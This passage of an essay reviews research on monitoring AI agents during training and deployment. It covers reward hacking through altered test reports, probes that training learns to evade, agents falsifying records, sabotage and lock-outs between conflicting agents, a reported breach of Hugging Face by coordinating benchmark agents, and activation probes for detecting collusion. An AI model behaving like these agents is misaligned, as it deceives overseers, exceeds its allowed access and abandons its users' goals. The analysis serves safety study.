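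*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked an undesirable behaviour while a model was learning it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on programming tasks with loopholes. The model could, for example, end a program before the tests ran, or alter the test report so that failures appeared as passes. During training, the researchers measured how often the model used the loopholes and how often its written reasoning contained terms related to hacking. This shows that a harmful behaviour can leave a measurable trace. But the study tracked only one model, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had put the loopholes there.

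### Sudden changes

The safety argument for tracking assumes that harmful strategies leave traces before they do harm, that people can recognise those traces, and that intervening at that stage is easier than repairing the agents after training. Studies so far show that learning leaves measurable traces, but not that harmful learning leaves them before the harm occurs.

Agents sometimes change abruptly, as AlphaZero did early in training, and tracking may then give little warning. But an abrupt change in one agent can have a gradual cause in another. In the doorway game, agent 1's average reward for going is 1 − 6q, where q is the probability that agent 2 goes. Suppose q rises by one percentage point per checkpoint, from 10 to 17 per cent. Agent 1's average reward for going then falls by 0.06 each time, from 0.40 at the first checkpoint to 0.04 at the second-last and −0.02 at the last. Its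 best choice switches from going to waiting in a single step. Tracking only agent 1's actions would give no warning of this switch, but it could be predicted several checkpoints ahead by calculating the average reward for going against each new copy of agent 2.

This reply works only if the developer knows which quantity to follow. If learning is chaotic, the warning is also reliable for only a short time.

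When agents train in a simulator, a habit that appears suddenly harms nobody, and the developer has until release to find it. The developer can then return to the last harmless checkpoint and repeat that part of the training with more frequent saves. This doesn't help if agents can do damage before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an internal test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

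The training history can help a developer decide what to test, even if she has until the release and could wait to test only the finished agents. In hide-and-seek, for example, a tester who knows that earlier seekers climbed ramps would think to test the finished agents with a ramp left unlocked.

### Unknown targets and false alarms

People cannot fit a probe for a danger they have not thought of. Methods that detect any change in behaviour, such as the clustering used by Omidshafiei and colleagues, avoid this problem but also flag many harmless changes. Agents change constantly as they learn, and most of what they learn is what the developer wants.

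Suppose, for illustration, that one abrupt change in a hundred is harmful, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of the harmful changes and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so the developer would have to investigate six or seven alarms for each harmful change she found. This may be acceptable for a small group of robots, but probably not if every investigation takes weeks.

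*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about how to interpret bad behaviour in AI models, argues that a bad action isn't enough to conclude that a model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. When researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A box that swings across a walkway is still dangerous whatever the reason, but the reason affects which correction will work.

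The opposite mistake is to trust a measurement that means less than it appears to. Poupart and colleagues warn that methods for explaining trained networks are prone to illusions and often produce numbers that predict little. They call for standard ways to evaluate these methods, including tests in situations unlike those in training. To test tracking, one team could plant harmful habits in some training runs, and another team could try to find them without being told where they are. This would measure both missed habits and false alarms.

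### Training agents to satisfy the measure

Suppose a probe reliably detects that robot 1 is heading for the walkway, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever this happens. Robot 1 can avoid the penalty by giving up the short way. But its network can also learn to represent the short way in a form the probe doesn't detect, which earns more reward because the short way still saves time. The developer may then conclude from the probe that the problem is solved, although the box still crosses the walkway.

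A milder version of the problem arises if the developer never uses the probe in training but discards the runs in which it detects the harmful habit. Suppose the habit develops in 20 of 100 runs and the probe detects 18 of them. Discarding those 18 leaves 82 runs, 2 of which have the habit. The risk falls from 20 to about 2.4 per cent, but the same probe will not find the last two.

Developers have two sensible responses to this objection. They can reserve some measurements for a final check and not use them in training or to choose between runs. They can also penalise the harm itself, in this case crossing the walkway, instead of a signal in the network. The simulator records where the box is, so robot 1 cannot avoid this penalty by changing how its network represents the route. This second option may not exist for harms that are hard to define or observe.

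The record may also be unreliable if agents can interfere with it. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to cover up what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR therefore recommends treating the tools for observing agents as critical to security. The simple agents in most of the studies above have no access to their own records, so this problem mainly affects language-model agents.

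### Whether acting early is easier

In the invented table, acting early looks easier. A developer who acts at checkpoint 3 has to correct only robot 1, but by checkpoint 4, robot 2 has learned to follow it. She can also go back to checkpoint 2 and lose only the training since then.

But going back does not remove the cause. If the developer resumes training with the same rewards, the robots may well learn the short way again, because it still earns more reward. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues rematched similarly soon returned to high prices. To prevent this, the developer has to change the reward, and she may be able to work out how from the finished robots alone. Altmann and colleagues fixed the doorway jam without any record of training.

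None of the results above compares an early correction with a late one, so the premise that early intervention is easier is still an assumption. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers would train many groups of agents on a task that often produces a harmful habit. They would correct half of the groups at the first sign of the habit and make the same correction in the other half after training. They could then compare how much extra training each half needed and how often the habit came back.

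Tracking takes computation, which developers have to weigh against the work of late repairs. Khlifi and colleagues note that even their simple diagnostics take more computation as the number of agents grows. Testing every combination of checkpoints quickly becomes impractical, since five robots with 100 checkpoints each form 10 billion combinations. To explain a single abrupt change, however, a developer needs only each robot's checkpoints from just before and just after it. For five robots, these form 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 3,200 test runs at 100 runs per combination.

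For language models, keeping a record of training may be easier than finding problems in it. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a security incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The relevant transcripts had existed for about seven months, but an earlier search for such incidents had missed them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning.

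If agents continue to learn after their release, the checkpoints from their original training gradually become out of date. Developers can stop the learning at release or keep saving and testing new copies. Tracking agents after release is less effective than tracking them in a simulator, because developers no longer choose the agents' partners and going back to an old checkpoint doesn't undo harm in the real world.

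### Tracing misbehaviour to a training run

A record of training can also help people find out why something went wrong. On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to METR's summary, the post covers the questions outside investigators should answer, the access they might need and how to share their findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations.

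Several of METR's questions are about training. Investigators should ask whether they can trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs that reinforced it, whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use automatic classifiers to search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

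For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes. These tests give stronger evidence than a probe because they change a possible cause instead of recording a correlation. They are also expensive, since some of the training must be repeated. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because if two parts of the data each produce the same behaviour, removing only one may change nothing.

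METR's proposal applies after an incident, so even a successful investigation wouldn't prove that tracking would have prevented it. But an investigation could show whether the behaviour left traces during training and how long before the incident they appeared. This would test the premise about early traces on real systems, which none of the studies of small groups can do. Companies would have to keep enough checkpoints and records from each training run to make this possible.

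Investigators have not had this kind of access. When researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An investigation this narrow can describe what the agents did but can hardly trace it to a training run. In October 2026, METR asked for access comparable to an employee's, including to training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

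Companies have since promised outsiders more insight into training. Anthropic says the evaluators it plans to admit would be able to observe training, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors. One of them, the research company Goodfire, is to use its tools for interpreting neural networks to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". This is close to the proposal to catch harmful behaviour while it forms, but Mother Jones notes that the terms of Goodfire's access are the vaguest of the four.

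## Groups of language-model agents, where interaction continues after training

Language-model agents often don't meet until after training, so a record of training doesn't cover their interactions. A company can start thirty copies of a trained model, give each one a computer, a task and access to a shared forum, and leave them to work for hours. Their behaviour changes during that time even though their networks stay the same, because whatever one agent writes may become part of what another observes.

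### What takes the place of a checkpoint

We can write the policy of a language-model agent as

π(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights of the network and hₜ for the context. The context is all the text the model has in front of it at step t, which includes its instructions, the messages and files it has read, and its own earlier actions. Training changes θ. After training, θ is fixed and only h changes. Two storeroom robots that learn who grips first store this custom in their weights, but two language models can store it in a message or a shared file. Checkpoints from before and after the agreement would then be identical.

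The agents still face non-stationarity, and a partner's behaviour can change much faster than in training, because a single message may be enough.

A developer who wants to know how the custom arose must therefore save the contexts and the shared files. She can then run a test similar to swapping checkpoints, in which she returns the agents to an earlier moment, deletes one message and lets them continue. She repeats this several times because language models choose their words partly at random. If the agents no longer follow the custom, the message was one of its causes. This takes much less computation than repeating part of the training. Fish and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they replaced the written reasoning of their pricing agents.

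Many models write down their reasoning before they act, and this text is also evidence. Researchers may find a cause in it that they would not have thought to fit a probe for, but the real cause may also be missing. How much they can learn from the text varies greatly from one group of agents to another.

Training still matters because the weights determine how an agent responds to what it reads. The context can explain why an agent followed another agent's order on a particular day, but we have to look at training to explain why it follows such orders at all.

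### Copies that act alike

In the experiments that Anthropic published with its pricing test in August 2026, copies of one model often made the same choice without agreeing on it. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another swarm, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose to write a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

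Anthropic attributes this to how similar the agents were. Two agents can act differently only if their context, model or surrounding software differs, and in these experiments all three were nearly the same.

Suppose each of 30 language-model agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average, three will make it, whether or not the agents resemble each other. But the chance that at least half of them make it together is about one in 28 million if they decide independently, and one in ten if they always decide alike. Testing a single agent would show the same 10 per cent error rate in both cases, so only a test of the group can reveal the difference.

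Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. This is plausible, but its report doesn't compare copies of one model with a mixed group, or copies given similar contexts with copies given different ones. We therefore don't know how much of the conformity comes from the model and how much from the shared instructions.

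In one of Anthropic's examples, similarity may not be the main cause. Agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

Similar agents may well all make the mistake of sending more requests, but the way the queue allocates places also rewards this. Suppose ten agents share a queue with 110 places, and the queue picks at random from the requests. If each agent sends one request per second, each gets 11 places on average. An agent that sends two gets 20 places and leaves the others with 10 each. Every agent gains by asking more often, whatever the others do. Once all of them have doubled their requests, they are back to 11 places each,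 with twice the traffic. Ten completely different models could end up in this position, much as the apple gatherers did when apples were scarce.

If a group of different models also flooded the queue, conformity would not be necessary for the failure, and using a variety of models would not prevent it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A forum may not be enough, because the ray-tracer agents had a way to communicate and still duplicated each other's work.

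### Working together or keeping apart

Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, using five models, and measured how many of the agents' proposed changes were accepted into the shared code. In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Most of the changes proposed by Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents were accepted.

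A second measurement suggests that this does not reflect better teamwork. For each agent, Anthropic calculated how much of the files it worked on had been written by others. The figure was low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and a good deal of shared work. The games were bad in every version, and telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference to them.

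Some swarms developed a useful division of labour. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Those running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic told another set of agents, which worked separately, to search only the core of each project, and they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the swarm's flaws were in the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there for the same number of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that communication made the search more efficient.

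### Facts that stay with one agent

The clearest evidence that a group can fail where one agent would succeed comes from an Anthropic experiment in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual agents together pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. In the control, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

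The models could therefore evaluate the facts, so the failure must lie in how the group shared or used them. Anthropic compares it to human groups, in which people either don't mention what only they know or don't insist on it once the others agree. These are different problems, and the result doesn't show which happened more often. The agents' messages could show whether an agent never mentioned a fact or the others ignored it.

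A related experiment tested whether agents trust each other too much. One agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the rate of lying was higher, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

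Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make them less likely to listen to a lone agent that has better information. The argument is sensible, but testing it directly would require varying the agents' scepticism and measuring both effects.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In one of these experiments, three copies of a model received the same program, and each had to translate it into a different programming language from the others. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in actual use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

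The agents soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, lock each other out and, in some cases, disguise what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were won by force or remained unsettled.

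In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and negotiating a truce. A truce also does not guarantee that users get what they wanted. In many successful episodes, the agents cleaned up their malicious programs and asked for a human to decide. In several with Mythos 5, however, they held a tournament to find the fastest version of the program, and the losers dropped their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust planned to propose tests that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. This plan was visible in its written reasoning but not in the agreement.

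Anthropic suspects that success depends on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do and knows when to stop and ask a person. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated endlessly because they did not consider the other agents' goals. The agents' own words fit this explanation, but the five or so models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic reports no experiment that changes only this factor.

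Researchers could test this simply by telling each agent at the start that two colleagues have received different orders. If the sabotage mostly disappeared, the agents' mistaken belief in hostile intent would be an important cause. If it continued, the incompatible orders alone would be enough to cause it. In either case, the conflict began with the orders people gave, much as the jam at the doorway began with how the designer had divided the goal.

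### Explaining the Hugging Face attack afterwards

In Anthropic's experiments, the researchers designed the situation and can repeat it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to use records from a far larger group of agents to reconstruct what it had done. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI doing this.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, roughly 95 per cent of them running on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

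According to the investigators, the trouble started with impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to break in. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found each other and began working on methods that would help all of them. They soon had answers that would have passed, but they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check in place. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked.

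This explanation required reading the agents' text. Someone who knew only the rules of the test would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop. They continued because a false belief spread through the group, and nobody could have found that belief by looking only at the rewards.

The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 cited helping other agents or the group. When the classifiers could assign each agent only one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The reasons the agents wrote down may not be what caused them to act, and the investigators had no time to check the classification carefully.

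Once the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

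The agents had also divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and recruiters sometimes pressured those that hesitated.

### How a custom spread, and how the board came back

The investigators could use the records to trace some of the group's customs from their beginnings. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, invented the same thing because the main list of messages had become too long. Later that day, an agent looked into another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt this "new convention". Unlike a count of mailboxes, the agents' written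 reasoning shows which of them copied the idea and which came up with it themselves.

Agents were already leaving each other messages in June. OpenAI paused some of its tests in early July and says it erased the messages before restarting on 7 July. Within about a day, new agents had set up a board. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of that board, started the one that the attackers would use.

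If the board had depended on one unusual agent or a lucky series of messages, erasing the messages would probably have ended it. But agents started again twice in a short time, which suggests that the causes were the situation and the models.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, or the 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. They relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits and ran to well over a thousand pages. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis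 but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

An incomplete record can also mislead people. During their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They mistook the main coordinating agent's name for the name of a project phase until their third visit, when they also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. By the end, they believed they had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents had done on the board.

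The transcripts come almost entirely from agents that used the board, so more transcripts of the same kind would not show why these agents joined it and tens of thousands of others did not. To test whether impossible tasks were the cause, researchers would have to compare how often agents with possible tasks and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. So they could not delete a message, let the agents continue and see whether they still attacked. The account of what happened is detailed and mostly convincing, but the explanation of why depends on what the agents wrote and on the order of events.

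The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it leaves open why the agents were willing to give up their own tasks for others, perhaps the most puzzling part of the incident. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain it. According to an OpenAI presentation, agents had also been using unsanctioned boards during training since May. If so, a sign of the later behaviour was present about two months before the attack. The investigators examined neither point, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report.

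### Combining readings from several agents

The agents on the board wrote openly about cheating. Others might coordinate without putting it into words, or hide messages in harmless-looking text, which is called steganography. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore looked for collusion in the agents' internal activations. They fitted a linear probe that gives each agent j a score

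sⱼ = zⱼ · d

where zⱼ is the list of the agent's activations and d is the direction that best separates colluding from honest agents in the training examples. A second step combines the scores into one number for the group, because the monitor doesn't know in advance which agents might be colluding.

The simplest method uses the highest score in the group. Another, called Deception Split, takes a group of four and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0. The highest score is 2.1 and the split is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. Both are high, which suggests collusion. If an unfamiliar topic raises all four scores to 2.0, the highest score still looks suspicious, but the split is 0. The split would also be 0 if all four agents were colluding to the same degree. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar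 the agents' activations are to each other. The last two methods each train another classifier, one on summary figures such as the variance of the scores and the other on all the agents' activations, sorted by score.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, two members had instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. The researchers then tested the probes, without further training, on six other kinds of task, including sabotaging code reviews and manipulating share prices. They also tested them on blackjack games in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to another through casual conversation.

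The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best of the five methods for each model and type of task.

| Model | Committee votes | Other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
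| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the transcripts was a much less effective way to detect collusion. Language models that judged the transcripts without special preparation could not tell collusive games from non-collusive ones. After seeing examples from the committee votes, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of 20 collusive games.

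These figures are somewhat optimistic because they depend on already knowing which method works best. Comparing activations scored a perfect 1.00 for Qwen3-32B at blackjack but 0.48, about chance, on the other tasks. No method was best in every case, and the researchers argue that no method is likely to be, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion affects each of them.

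An AUROC of 0.9 may also be too low for practical use. When false alarms are limited to 1 per cent of honest runs, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B detects 38 per cent of the collusion in tasks other than blackjack. Collusion is harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents, two of them colluding, the AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.58 on the same tasks, although collusion in blackjack remained easy to detect.

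The method requires access to the activations of every agent. A company that runs all the agents has this access, but nobody has it when agents from different companies interact in a market. Agents may also behave differently if they know about the monitoring. Rose and colleagues cite a later study by Das and others in which the agents had learned of the monitoring. The probes still mostly ranked colluding agents above honest ones, but a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more of the colluding agents.

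### Instructed and emergent collusion

All the colluding agents in these tests had orders to collude. This makes the examples easy to label, but a probe may learn to recognise secret orders instead of collusion. The researchers varied the scenarios' wording and subjects to reduce this risk. They also kept only runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out their plan, which probably made the examples clearer than many real cases would be.

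Emergent collusion, in which nobody tells the agents to collude, is a harder test. Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi and others in which two agents accept or reject each other's work. A fault in the environment makes messages too short for the agents to check the work properly, but some accept it anyway. In 48 runs of ten rounds each, the researchers counted 229 rounds out of 480 in which at least one agent colluded.

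The probes from the committee votes did much worse here. The classifier that uses all the agents' activations reached 0.73, and comparing activations reached 0.64. The other three methods, including the highest score and the split, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. A difference between agents is not a reliable sign when there are only two and both may be colluding, but this can't explain why the highest score also failed. It seems more likely that the direction d, learned from agents with secret orders, has little to do with what happens inside an agent that accepts work it hasn't checked.

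Claude Sonnet 5 judged the agents' written justifications and reflections and found the coordination stated in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds, so reading the text would hardly have helped. The agents may have been hiding an understanding between them, or each may simply have judged the work carelessly, with nothing to hide. The researchers leave this open. If carelessness is the explanation, a deception probe's negative result was correct, and "collusion" describes the outcome but not its cause.

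Researchers could help decide between these explanations by forcing one agent to reject the other's work, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut. Agents with a tacit understanding might retaliate in the next round, while careless agents would probably keep accepting the work. Researchers could also fix the fault and see whether the agents start checking.

Rose and colleagues propose to improve the detection of collusion by accumulating evidence over many rounds, though they have not tested this. In each round, the monitor calculates a number e whose average, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 if nobody is colluding, and multiplies it by the numbers from earlier rounds. If nobody is colluding, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 100 will wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest groups, however long it runs. If every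 round of collusion gave e = 2, the alarm would come after seven rounds, when the product reaches 128.

This can turn a weak signal into a reliable one, which might help with the sabotage and share-price tasks. It can't help where the scores are the same with and without collusion, as they nearly were for three of the methods in the emergent case. That case would need a better probe, perhaps one trained on emergent examples. To get those examples, researchers would first have to decide which of the 229 rounds were collusion and which were carelessness.

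## Whether understanding prevents harm, and what can be done without it

Explanations can help prevent harm only if they are accurate, and people often can't judge their accuracy by reading them. For example, a developer who mistakes carelessness for collusion may close the agents' private channel and find that nothing changes. Developers can also try to prevent harm without explaining the agents' behaviour. They can rule out dangerous actions before training, test agents with partners they have never encountered, or change the rules and rewards.

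### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the agent reaches its decisions. Suppose robot 2 stops whenever someone stands on the walkway. A developer might conclude that it has learned to stop for people, but it may be reacting to a warning light that comes on when someone steps onto the walkway. Both explanations fit everything she has seen, but if the second is right, the robot would not stop for a person when the light fails. She can find out which is right by switching the light on when nobody is there.

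Researchers used to skip this step quite often. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and researchers have used such maps to explain how agents play video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. In 40 of these claims, the researchers used what the map highlighted to explain the agent's behaviour. They supported only 3 of the 46 claims with further experiments.

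Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker in some positions and stronger in others, so it depended partly on the tunnel's location.

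The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In the first, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the character the agent controlled. Changing the score in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed, so the maps could not show how the agent used the score. The second tested the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more strongly when they were close to the agent, as if it were watching them in order to escape. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

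In two of the three tests, the researchers measured the maps and not the agent's play. The results therefore show that the maps are poor evidence that the agent takes tunnels or nearby enemies into account, but they don't prove that it ignores them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by intervening. Mi and colleagues did roughly this with their herd when they retrained the prey without certain inputs.

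### Messages that nobody uses

Communication between agents is just as easy to misread. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues found agents that signalled even though no other agent was listening.

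In their experiment, two agents repeatedly chose actions at the same time, and a new random payoff table determined their rewards in each round. Both agents could see both players' payoffs. Before acting, each sent the other a message from a small set of symbols that had no meaning at the start. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated speaker consistency:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

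The sum runs over all actions a and messages m of one agent, and p(a, m) is how often the two occur together. If an agent chooses two actions equally often and always announces which one is coming, SC is 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its actions, SC is 0. The trained agents reached 0.20 when they had two actions to choose from. The researchers examined some of the agents closely, and one of these clearly signalled its next action.

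The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver. The receiver could learn nothing from these messages, yet speaker consistency was still 0.20. They also checked whether a different message would have changed the receiver's choice for agents from the original training. The message made practically no difference in 89 per cent of test games with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

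The signals were a by-product of how the researchers had built the agents. Each agent used the same network layers to choose its action and its message. These layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so any message computed from them was likely to be related to the action, even when the part that produced the messages was untrained. When each agent had separate networks for acting and messaging, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. The receiver also had little to gain from listening, because it could already predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff tables as from the messages.

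An auditor who measured only speaker consistency would probably conclude that these agents coordinate through messages, and might recommend closing the channel. Closing the channel to see whether performance drops isn't a sufficient test either. Networks can fail on unfamiliar input, so the agents might do worse without messages even if the messages contained nothing useful. A better test is to replace a message with another that the sender could have sent, and measure how the receiver responds. Lowe and colleagues used very simple games and don't claim that useless signals are common.

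### Recent tests of faithfulness

A common test is to remove the information an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Removing the same amount of non-critical information should make little difference. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) applied a similar test to teams of three, four and five agents that had to pass information to each other to navigate, get through a narrow passage or find a landmark. It compared three methods for identifying which teammates influence an agent's decision.

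Suppose robot 1 moves at a speed of 0.8, and an explanation attributes this to robot 2. Without robot 2's messages, robot 1 would move at 0.3, and this difference of 0.5 indicates how necessary the messages are. With only robot 2's messages, it would move at 0.7, a difference of 0.1, and a smaller difference here means the messages are closer to sufficient. The explanation's score is the first difference minus the second, which is 0.4, and higher scores are better.

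GraphMask, which either keeps or drops each connection between agents, generally did worst. GNNExplainer, which gives each connection a weight, had the best scores. The simplest method reads off the agent's attention, the weights that its network gives to its teammates' messages. It did less well, but improved considerably when training included a penalty for spreading attention evenly. With the penalty, attention became the most faithful explanation of the three in all tasks, with little or no loss in performance.

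This is useful evidence for groups, but only developers willing to train their agents differently can benefit from the improvement. The results also show that the verdict can depend on the choice of test. With the penalty, the connections GraphMask selected became more nearly sufficient but less necessary, so its explanations improved by one standard and got worse by the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the problem is general. Criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently because they differ in the comparisons they make, how they assess each one and how they combine the results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls validating faithfulness an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly.

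Explanations written by language models are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had language models explain three agents in the survival game Crafter. One agent looked for diamonds, one hoarded items, and one had learned to avoid attacking monsters. To score each explanation, they had a second language model use it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations. They then ran the agent in those situations and counted the correct predictions.

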